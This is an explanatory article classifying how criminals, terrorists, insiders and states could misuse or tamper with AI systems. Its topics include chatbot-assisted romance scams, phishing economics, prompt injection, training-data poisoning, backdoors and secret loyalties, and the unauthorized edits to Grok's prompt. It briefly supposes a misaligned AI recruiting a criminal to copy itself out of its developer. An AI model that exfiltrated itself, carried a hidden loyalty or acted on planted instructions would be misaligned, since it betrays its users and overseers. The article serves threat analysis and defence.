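# How scammers, terrorists and power-seeking actors could exploit AI systems: a taxonomy of threats

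## What a threat model of AI misuse contains

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. Those people can be anyone from a fraudster with a chatbot subscription to a head of government, and the harm can range from an emptied savings account to an engineered epidemic. A threat model is a structured account of one way this could happen. It describes who might cause the harm, what access to AI they would have, what steps they would take and who would be harmed. AI companies write threat models to work out which abilities to test for in a new system and what they need to block before release.

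Most of these systems are general-purpose language models. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text, after which they can hold a conversation, write software or, as "agents", carry out long tasks with access to files, email and the web. A model that drafts an affectionate message for an honest user can draft the same message for a scammer. Because the two messages may differ only in the sender's purpose, a threat model starts with people and then considers the technology.

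### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, separates four sources of severe harm by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to do something harmful against the developer's intent, such as helping with a cyberattack on a power station. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly acts against what its developer intended. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The fourth source, structural risk, covers damage from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems where no single one is at fault.

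Sorting threats this way is useful because measures against a bad person differ from measures against a bad system. Real cases can still fall into more than one category. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company that built it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. But they think an alignment method could, in principle, avoid this effect.

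The scope of the term "misuse" is less settled. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts any catastrophe that results from human decisions about AI, including slow social decay that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues use a much narrower definition, which requires that the harm go against the developer's wishes. Oddly, this excludes a chief executive who secretly has the company's own model built to serve the chief executive. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no such condition and defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. NIST's definition is better for a taxonomy that includes people who want power, since some of them may run AI companies.

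### The parts, filled in for one case

A threat model is built from what NIST calls "threat profiles". Each profile covers the malicious task, the actor, how the actor could use the AI model for that task, and how harm would result. NIST also asks developers to write out the whole chain of tasks that leads to the harm and mark where the model is relevant. Often it is relevant to only a few tasks, and the rest depend on equipment, distribution or physical work. One ability can appear in several profiles because different actors would use it differently. For example, a criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

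These elements can usefully be split further into seven parts: actor, aim, access, induced behaviour (what the actor wants the AI system to do), target, path to harm, and the safeguards in the way. Romance scams make a good first case because insiders have described to researchers how they work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates force trafficked people to court strangers by text message. The paper divides the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

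| Part | The romance scammer |
|---|---|
| Actor | A crime syndicate with a large staff, many of them working under coercion |
| Aim | Money |
| Access | Ordinary accounts with a commercial chatbot, reached through software that disguises the user's location |
| Induced behaviour | Warm, fluent, attentive messages in the victim's language and in the voice of an invented person |
| Target | Lonely or trusting people with savings |
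| Path to harm | Mass messages find a prospect (Hook); weeks of daily conversation build trust (Line); senior staff press the victim to "invest" on a fake cryptocurrency platform (Sinker) |
| Safeguards | Training that makes a chatbot disclose that it is an AI, and filters that scan messages for harmful content |

Filling in the path shows where AI matters. In one mapped compound division, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, which consist of scripted, repetitive text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Experienced people still handle the Sinker stage, because a clumsy move there wastes weeks of work.

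Gressel and colleagues then tested the Line stage. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted over WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent the researchers had built from two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. The sample was small and drawn largely from around one university, and the human partners had only six hours of training, while a real scammer has months of practice. The result suggests that models of early 2025 could pass as human for a week and use the rapport they built to get people to comply, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot outperforms a professional scammer.

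A single instruction stopped the models from disclosing that they were AI. The three content filters that the researchers tried flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because the individual messages contained hardly anything to flag. Even so, the researchers had no reports of a syndicate that had automated the whole scam. Insiders explained that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

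### Tool or tampering

A scammer can use a chatbot to defraud someone who isn't using it and may never learn that it was involved. An actor can also tamper with an AI system so that it harms the people who rely on it.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) opens with a fictional example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives plant material in public collections of code, and an American company unknowingly trains its coding agent on it. The agent then introduces subtle security flaws whenever it detects that it is working on American software. Banks and defence contractors install the software, and the operatives use the flaws to break in. No user in this story asks the AI for anything harmful; the programmers ask only for working code.

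The two routes have appeared in the literature from early on, under various names. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers only those who deploy AI technology or compromise an AI system to undermine someone else's security. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the first route "malicious use" and the second "malicious abuse". Criminologists speak of crimes with AI and crimes against AI. Hayward and Maas, as cited in *Deviant Machines* (2026), added crimes by AI, where it becomes hard to attribute the act to a person. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), however, much of the literature treats AI primarily as a tool that humans use.

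Some forms of tampering are harder to detect than others. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The crudest subversion is a political slant across all of a model's answers, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A secret loyalty would be the hardest to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines this as a property that makes a model covertly advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, while it appears to operate normally. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models could not scheme for a principal across many situations, but that models might gain this ability in the near future. Attackers usually tamper with a model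 through data poisoning (planting material in its training data) or, once a system is running, prompt injection (hiding instructions in content that it reads).

The two routes differ in who bears the harm, which is hard to tell from the technique alone. A scammer who finds wording that gets a chatbot past its refusals has manipulated the system, but this is still tool use because the victim is a stranger at the other end of a text conversation. One route can also prepare the other, as when tampering makes tool use possible. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The resulting backdoor let users bypass the model's safeguards.

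The distinction matters most for defence. When an actor uses AI as a tool, the company that provides it receives the malicious request and has a chance to refuse it. After tampering, the requests are innocent, so training the model to refuse harmful ones doesn't help, and defenders have to inspect the training data, the model or its output. Tampering can also reach more people. A scam syndicate harms the people it contacts, one conversation at a time, whereas a tampered coding agent puts everyone who installs its code at risk.

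### What the actors want

Most threat models that researchers write involve one of three aims, and each requires different behaviour from the AI. Actors who want money need output that is cheap, plausible and repeatable, since a fraud that fails with most people can still make money. Actors who want mass harm or terror need expert help with a few hard steps they cannot take alone, and one success may be enough. Actors who want power need lasting obedience, either from AI systems that replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order or from a widely trusted system that secretly favours them.

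Sorting actors by aim groups them differently from the more familiar sorting by identity. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, company insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the actors likely to carry out tampering. An insider might be working for a foreign service, for a cause or out of a personal grievance. Identity is a good guide to an actor's resources and access, but predicting what the actor would try to get out of the AI requires knowing its aim. Threat models that start from different aims and routes rank the actors in different orders.

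### Uplift, marginal risk and safeguards

An actor could use AI for some harm without AI making that harm more likely. Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. Researchers measure it in uplift studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes these studies as comparisons between people with access to an AI system and people with a baseline such as the internet alone.

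How much uplift an AI system gives depends heavily on the baseline. A chatbot gives the romance syndicate little uplift over a coerced worker who already writes good English, and it may not lower the syndicate's costs at all. It gives a lot when the same worker has to court someone in Arabic or Portuguese.

Marginal risk is the risk that a given AI system adds to what existed without it. NIST treats risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its magnitude, so in the simplest form

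marginal risk = (probability × magnitude with the system) − (probability × magnitude without it).

Uplift concerns one actor and one task. Marginal risk also depends on how many actors gain that uplift, how many of them want to do harm, and what other barriers remain. A model might give a would-be attacker considerable uplift compared with a library but add almost no marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already free to download. If developers compare each new model only with those already on the market, every release can appear to add negligible risk while the total risk climbs. Also measuring against a fixed earlier date would reveal this increase.

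A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train a model to refuse harmful requests. They can also add classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers), ban accounts, or limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users. They also need ordinary security to prevent theft of the model. Some safeguards are outside the AI industry, such as the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA run on their orders.

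Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

Many of these safeguards cannot be relied on for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot monitor or recall a copy on someone else's computer or ban its owner, and the owner can retrain it until it no longer refuses requests. According to the same update, such models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a safeguard that exists only on closed models may delay an actor by only months. That delay can still be useful. NIST suggests releasing a model in stages so that, for example, security professionals have time to fix software flaws before everyone has the model that finds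 them.

### Two earlier taxonomies

Later work most often builds on the taxonomy that Brundage and colleagues developed from a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They sorted threats by the kind of security at stake. Digital security covered automated hacking and personalised fraud, physical security covered attacks with drones or hijacked vehicles, and political security covered surveillance and propaganda. They also predicted that AI would ease the trade-off between an attack's scale and its effectiveness by reducing the labour needed for deception. Evidence from the scam compounds now partly supports this prediction. However, the scheme is poorly suited to classifying actors. A fraudster with a cloned voice and a state's hackers both fall under digital security, though they have little else in common, and a terrorist group could fall under any of the three categories.

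In a 2023 paper on catastrophic AI risks, Hendrycks and co-authors divided malicious use into bioterrorism, the deliberate release of rogue AI agents, persuasive AI, and the concentration of power. These categories are of different kinds, since bioterrorism is a type of attack, persuasive AI is a capability, and the concentration of power is an outcome. The paper does cover "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations as well as "bottom-up" misuse by terrorists. Reserving powerful AI for a few trusted parties would hinder terrorists but help anyone among those parties who wanted to rule.

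## How people change what an AI system does

An actor's influence over an AI system depends largely on which parts of it the actor can change. In pretraining, the developer trains a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller and mostly private sets of examples and ratings to turn the model into an assistant or agent. Once the model is in service, the company adds standing instructions (the "system prompt"), which the model receives before every conversation. The user's request also affects the model's behaviour, as do any webpages, emails or files the model reads to answer it. Someone with an ordinary account controls only the request, while a senior engineer at the company may be able to change all of these.

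### Asking, and altering a downloaded copy

Misleading a chatbot requires only an account, so every kind of actor can try it. The user invents an innocent purpose, or words the request so that the model doesn't refuse as it was trained to. Each attempt affects only one conversation, and the person harmed is usually outside it, like the target of a scam message. This method tends to fail because the provider receives every request, so staff who notice a wording that works can block it and close the accounts that used it.

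A public conversation with a chatbot can also harm bystanders. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported.

Ordinary users might also make a longer-lasting change. Some companies train later versions of a model on users' reactions to its answers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a group could get a model to give bad answers and then rate them highly, which would gradually shift its behaviour for everyone. They cite no case of this happening.

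A person who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning. This takes some technical skill and computing power but no one's permission. The change lasts as long as the altered copy does. If the owner only wants a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, the people at risk are those the owner targets. But the owner could also build in a backdoor and offer the copy to others, which would put the people who install it at risk.

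*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to put such a backdoor into Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 harmful training examples, and commonly worked with about 1,000 or more. Success depended on the number of harmful examples rather than their share of the data, so a large amount of clean data gave no protection. The attacker still needed enough harmless examples to keep the behaviour hidden. Without them, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, so testers could catch it without knowing the trigger. The paper's recommended detection system caught every case in its test, with false alarms on 1.73% of harmless ones. An attacker must also persuade people to install the altered copy instead of the original from its developer.

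### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

When an AI agent opens a webpage, the page's text and the user's instructions reach the model together, with no reliable boundary between them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text that the agent may follow as though it came from the user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation and only has to place text where the agent will read it. Anyone who can send an email can do this. The victim is usually the agent's own user, whose private data the agent might leak. The attack may affect only one task or recur with every agent that reads the same page.

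To find out how common this is, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrasings and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The true number must be higher, because the search could find only phrasings on their list. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387.

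Site owners, not criminals, had planted most of these injections, accounting for 81% of the main sample. Across all the sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The injections mostly failed in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%, and compliance fell to about 1% or less when the input preserved the page's structure.

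Determined attackers have had more success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least. How a company had trained its models mattered more than how capable they were. The survey of agent security cites tests on commercial coding agents in which 50–80% of attacks worked. The competition's stricter standard may explain part of the gap, since an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it. But the contestants could watch the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

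Even the lowest of these rates is not very reassuring when attempts are almost free. If 0.5% of injected emails worked, an attacker who sent a thousand would succeed about five times. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only summarise a page can mislead its user, but one that can make payments could empty an account unless it has to ask a person first.

### Sabotage and subversion

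An attacker who can reach the training data or the model itself has a wider choice of harms. One is what Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, which might make a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Developers would probably notice, because they constantly measure performance. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone would invest much in sabotage yet, but they expect states to become interested once AI is central to weapons, just as states have sabotaged nuclear programmes.

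Subversion leaves the model working well and comes in three grades: broad bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. A broad bias is easy to detect but hard to remove, because the developer would have to trace it to particular documents among trillions of words, and because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

A backdoor is more selective, changing a system's behavior only when a specific trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that performs normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. Ordinary tests would miss the fault unless they happened to include the marking.

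A model with a secret loyalty, the most sophisticated grade, would need no trigger. It would work out how to advance its principal's interests in each new situation. Banerjee and Aarne think this differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same method could plant both. Poisoned data that produces a simple bias in a weak model might therefore produce scheming in a much stronger one. But they are unsure whether an outsider who can only add text to the public web could shape a model's behaviour precisely enough for that.

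### Poisoning public training data

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get harmful text into a model's pretraining data. A lone researcher did this by planting the text that opened a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1. The attacker needs no contact with the company but has little control over the outcome. The text may never enter the training data or may not have the intended effect, so Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". If it works, the resulting behaviour can last as long as the model is in use and could harm anyone who relies on it.

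Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

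An attack with 100 poisoned documents was too small to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their data. During fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack with a fixed number of poisoned ones, which agrees with the later result in *SilentCall*.

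The experiment is too limited to support Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial ones. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether such text would get past a company's filters. They did not put the pretrained models through post-training either, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, of little use to an attacker who wants more than disruption.

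Two studies from 2026 fill some of these gaps. On filtering, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text would survive if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

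0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. However, they tested only one publicly available set of filters and posted nothing on real websites, whose spam defences might block many of the attempts. Better filters would help less than expected. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need a thousand times as much of it. That would still be a tiny fraction of a leading model's training data.

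Post-training can weaken the effect of text planted in the training data. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, a bias a seller might want in product recommendations. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, it shifted the pretrained models' preferences by about 19 percentage points. After post-training on clean examples, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

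A backdoor can survive the same process much better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor's trigger was meant to make the agent run a command giving an outsider control of the user's machine. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A different kind of trigger reached only 10.5% in the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well on ability tests as agents trained on clean data.

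Post-training on clean data weakened the effect of poisoning more in Graf and colleagues' larger models than in their smaller ones, while the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment was stronger in larger models. One plausible explanation is that post-training covers many ordinary answers, where a broad bias would show, but never includes the backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct how the model responds to the trigger.

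The main experiment used far more than 250 poisoned documents, since 0.1% of that collection of text is about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used only 250, the agent never issued the harmful command in any of five runs. With 2,500, it issued the command on at most 1.4% of prompts. The rule that a constant number of documents is enough also looks doubtful for this behaviour. With the same kind of trigger, 50,000 documents produced the command on 21% of prompts in the middle-sized model but on less than 1% in the largest, although each figure comes from a single run.

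The 250-document result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can implant a simple behaviour in small and medium-sized models with little effort, but not that 250 documents would turn a commercial agent against its users. If half a million documents had to get through at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try nearly 400 million webpages. A lone activist could hardly do that, but a state might, and an insider could skip the web and add the documents directly. Nobody has published a test on models as large as the leading ones, which might need more poisoned documents or fewer. Because of this uncertainty, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since the attack has to appear there whatever triggered it.

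### Changes from inside a company

Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs a job at the company or a stolen login to change it. An attacker might also get in through contractors who supply the examples. An insider can study the company's filters and write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than public data, because they expect poisoned data to come from the public web. Even careful vetting might not be enough. In one published attack, Phantom Transfer, an AI filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had a full description of the attack. As with public data, the effect can last as long as the model is in use, and the harm falls on the model's users.

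Changing the standing instructions is much simpler, since it needs no training, and it affects every user at once. After one such change in May 2025, Grok began telling people on X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor for problems around the clock. It did not say who made the change or how they bypassed review. Grok's reply to one user blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited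 its prompt.

The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It was too conspicuous to go unnoticed for long. An instruction that slightly changed answers on only one subject might have lasted much longer. A subtler change that February had made Grok briefly ignore sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that change, too, on an employee's unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

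Review and publication can stop an employee who acts alone, but not the people with authority to approve a change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI itself instructed Grok in July 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, which led some users to complain of a political slant. Technically, this was the same kind of edit as the one in May. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's instructions only if the published version is complete. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted an instruction that the software developer Simon Willison could not find in the published prompts.

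### Theft and replacement

Stealing a model means copying its parameters from the company's computers, which takes either a serious break-in or help from inside. The thief can then do anything the owner of an open-weight model can do, possibly with a much more capable model. The effect is permanent. Anyone the thief targets is at risk, but the theft itself changes nothing for the company's own customers.

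An attacker can change what an AI system does by replacing its model with an altered one. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that this could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The company audits the model it trained, and the attacker then swaps in one that nobody has audited. The note suggests, as a guess, that leading AI companies could not reliably prevent such a swap, but it offers no evidence about particular companies.

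A swap should be easy to detect if somebody looks for it. A company can regularly compare the checksum of the model in service with that of the approved model. A checksum is a short code that changes whenever anything in a file changes. An attacker who could also alter the approved checksum would defeat the check, so Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each new deployment. Checksums are less useful during training, when the parameters are supposed to change constantly. For that stage, Forethought recommends a tamper-proof record of all the training data, so that nobody can add material without the auditors seeing it.

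### Which actors can use which route

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model, since they have the money, the skill and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders as moderately likely to try. They are particularly worried about executives, who can override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money, for whom ransomware or theft pays better than tampering with a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to prompt injection, which takes few resources and can reach an agent with access to somebody's money. For the routes they did not assess, the access each one requires is a reasonable first guide to who could use it.

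| Route | Criminals who want money | Terrorist groups | Company insiders | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading requests | Easy and cheap | Easy to try; the provider may notice | Possible, but they have better access | Easy, but exposes their activity to the provider |
| Altering an open-weight model | Within reach with some skill | Within reach with some skill | No advantage over outsiders | Easy |
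| Prompt injection | Cheap, with a direct payoff | Possible, with uncertain value | Possible, but they have better access | Useful against chosen targets |
| Poisoning public training data | Possible, but rarely worth the effort | The likeliest way for them to tamper with a model | Knowledge of the filters would help | Feasible on a large scale |
| Changing private data or standing instructions | Only with a recruited insider or stolen login | Only with a recruited insider or stolen login | Direct access, greatest for executives | Through recruits or hacking |
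| Stealing a model | Profitable but difficult | Beyond most groups | Possible for staff with access to the parameters | The most capable outsiders |
| Replacing a model | Difficult, with little payoff | Beyond most groups | Possible for staff who control deployment | Possible through recruits or hacking |

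## Scammers and others who want money

Criminals who want money mostly use AI as a tool, and mostly to communicate with victims. Scammers have to find victims, win their trust and ask them to pay, and nearly all of that work is writing messages. The groups behind romance scams also run fake investments, fake gambling sites and fake police fines, which follow much the same steps.

### From first contact to payment

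OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned from ChatGPT, breaks a scam into a "ping" (first contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). A network that OpenAI called Date Bait, very likely based in Cambodia, illustrates what scammers want from AI at these stages.

Scammers want fluent, attractive writing for the "ping", their first contact with a target, often in a language they don't speak well. The Date Bait gang used ChatGPT to write adverts for an invented dating agency, then paid to show them to Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what sort of woman he was looking for, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. Translation was also useful within the gang, because its supervisors spoke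 Chinese and its workers spoke Indonesian.

The zing requires a false identity that stays the same from day to day. On Telegram, staff and automated software shared the role of receptionist, then handed the man to a "mentor" who pressed him to complete a series of paid "missions". Some networks invent whole groups of people. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen people, all invented by the scammers, appeared to discuss their investments. The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in one block.

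It also takes patience, where software has its clearest advantage over a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from the company that makes Claude, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, though about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 of these personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people. It handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users paid for more messages with in-app coins, so the personas only had to keep them talking. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and the persona carried on regardless.

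Gressel and colleagues had not yet found full automation among scam syndicates in 2025. The dating apps came close to it, but they made their money from the chat itself rather than from a fake investment at the end.

Scammers often want forged documents by the sting stage. A second network in OpenAI's February report, called False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. It posed as at least six law firms that could recover the losses, and asked for fees in advance. It used ChatGPT to produce a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association, fake attorney registration records and bogus confidentiality agreements, which gave victims a reason not to ask anyone else for help. The network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) generated images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. It ran romance, investment, gambling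 and police-impersonation scams at the same time, apparently switching to whichever story worked.

Suspicious victims tend to ask for a call. At least three-quarters of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward mentioned AI-generated faces or voices, typically a face-swap for a brief "verification" video call. The dating-app studio instead paid real people to make the live calls. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) summarises work by Fang and colleagues, who built voice agents that carried out common telephone scams from start to finish on their own.

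People still tend to take over when a lot of money is at stake, as senior staff do in the romance syndicates. They have less reason to do so in a scam that takes $50 after a ten-minute chat, because losing one victim hardly matters.

### Why cheaper contact matters

AI could make scams more common without making them more convincing, by lowering the cost of contacting people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang contacts 100,000 people and 0.05% of them pay $1,000 each. The gang takes $50,000 from 50 victims, so it can profit only if the average contact costs less than $0.50.

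| Invented example: 100,000 contacts | Human labour | AI, equally persuasive | AI, one-fifth as persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | $0.60 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total cost | $60,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| People who pay $1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Takings | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$10,000 | +$45,000 | +$5,000 |

At $0.60 a contact, the scam loses money, so a sensible gang would not run it. At $0.05 it earns $45,000, even though people are no more likely to fall for it. Even a scammer much less effective than the human one would make a profit, as the last column shows.

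The break-even response rate is the cost of a contact divided by the payment. It falls from 0.06% (about one person in 1,700) to 0.005% (one in 20,000), so a gang can afford to approach people it used to ignore. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates drop prospects who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because weeks of conversation with them would take too much labour. If the conversation costs almost nothing, syndicates have less reason to drop anyone, and scams may reach people who were once too poor or too wary to be worth pursuing.

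Some evidence for this argument comes from an experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal private information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, to one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for a generic phishing email, 54% for emails written by human experts, and 54% for emails from an AI system that searched the web for each person and then wrote to them individually. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was only slightly higher, at 56%.

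With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points, so the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts. The comparison also reflected more than writing skill, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each of its emails. But labour costs used to prevent such tailoring. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for about four cents.

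Heiding and colleagues then estimated the profits. The expected takings from one email are the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to a payment, times the average payment. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks pay off and that a successful attack brings in $136:

AI: 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72 per email

Human expert: 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73 per email

The takings are almost the same, but an expert writes two such emails an hour, while a person supervising the AI can send sixty. After subtracting what each could have earned in an ordinary job at average Russian wages, the expert loses about $2 an hour and the person supervising the AI makes about $95. Building the system would cost around $16,000 in labour, so the attacker would need about 10,000 targets to break even.

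The 2.35% is the least reliable number here, since it comes from legitimate online marketing and nobody knows the equivalent for fraud. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Even with AI, scammers still have to buy adverts and accounts, evade bans, and launder what they steal. OpenAI thought targeted adverts were a key reason for Date Bait's reach, more so than the AI-written text.

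### How people respond to AI scammers

Later experiments suggest that 54% is high for an ordinary population. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on at least one. The volunteers received 268 emails in total, so the success rate was about 4.5% per email. The emails were based on templates rather than research on each person, which may account for much of the difference. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which might have made them more careful than usual.

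One of the prompts said the aim was to scam older people for money, and Meta's AI still wrote the email. The experiment showed that AI-written phishing fools some older people. But no group received human-written phishing, so the experiment can't show whether AI-written phishing fools more of them than the phishing they already get.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written phishing emails based on public social media posts with real phishing emails from an industry database. Two groups of participants each rated one kind, along with some harmless emails, and people found the AI-written ones less suspicious than the real ones. The participants only rated the emails, though, and someone who finds an email plausible might still not click on it.

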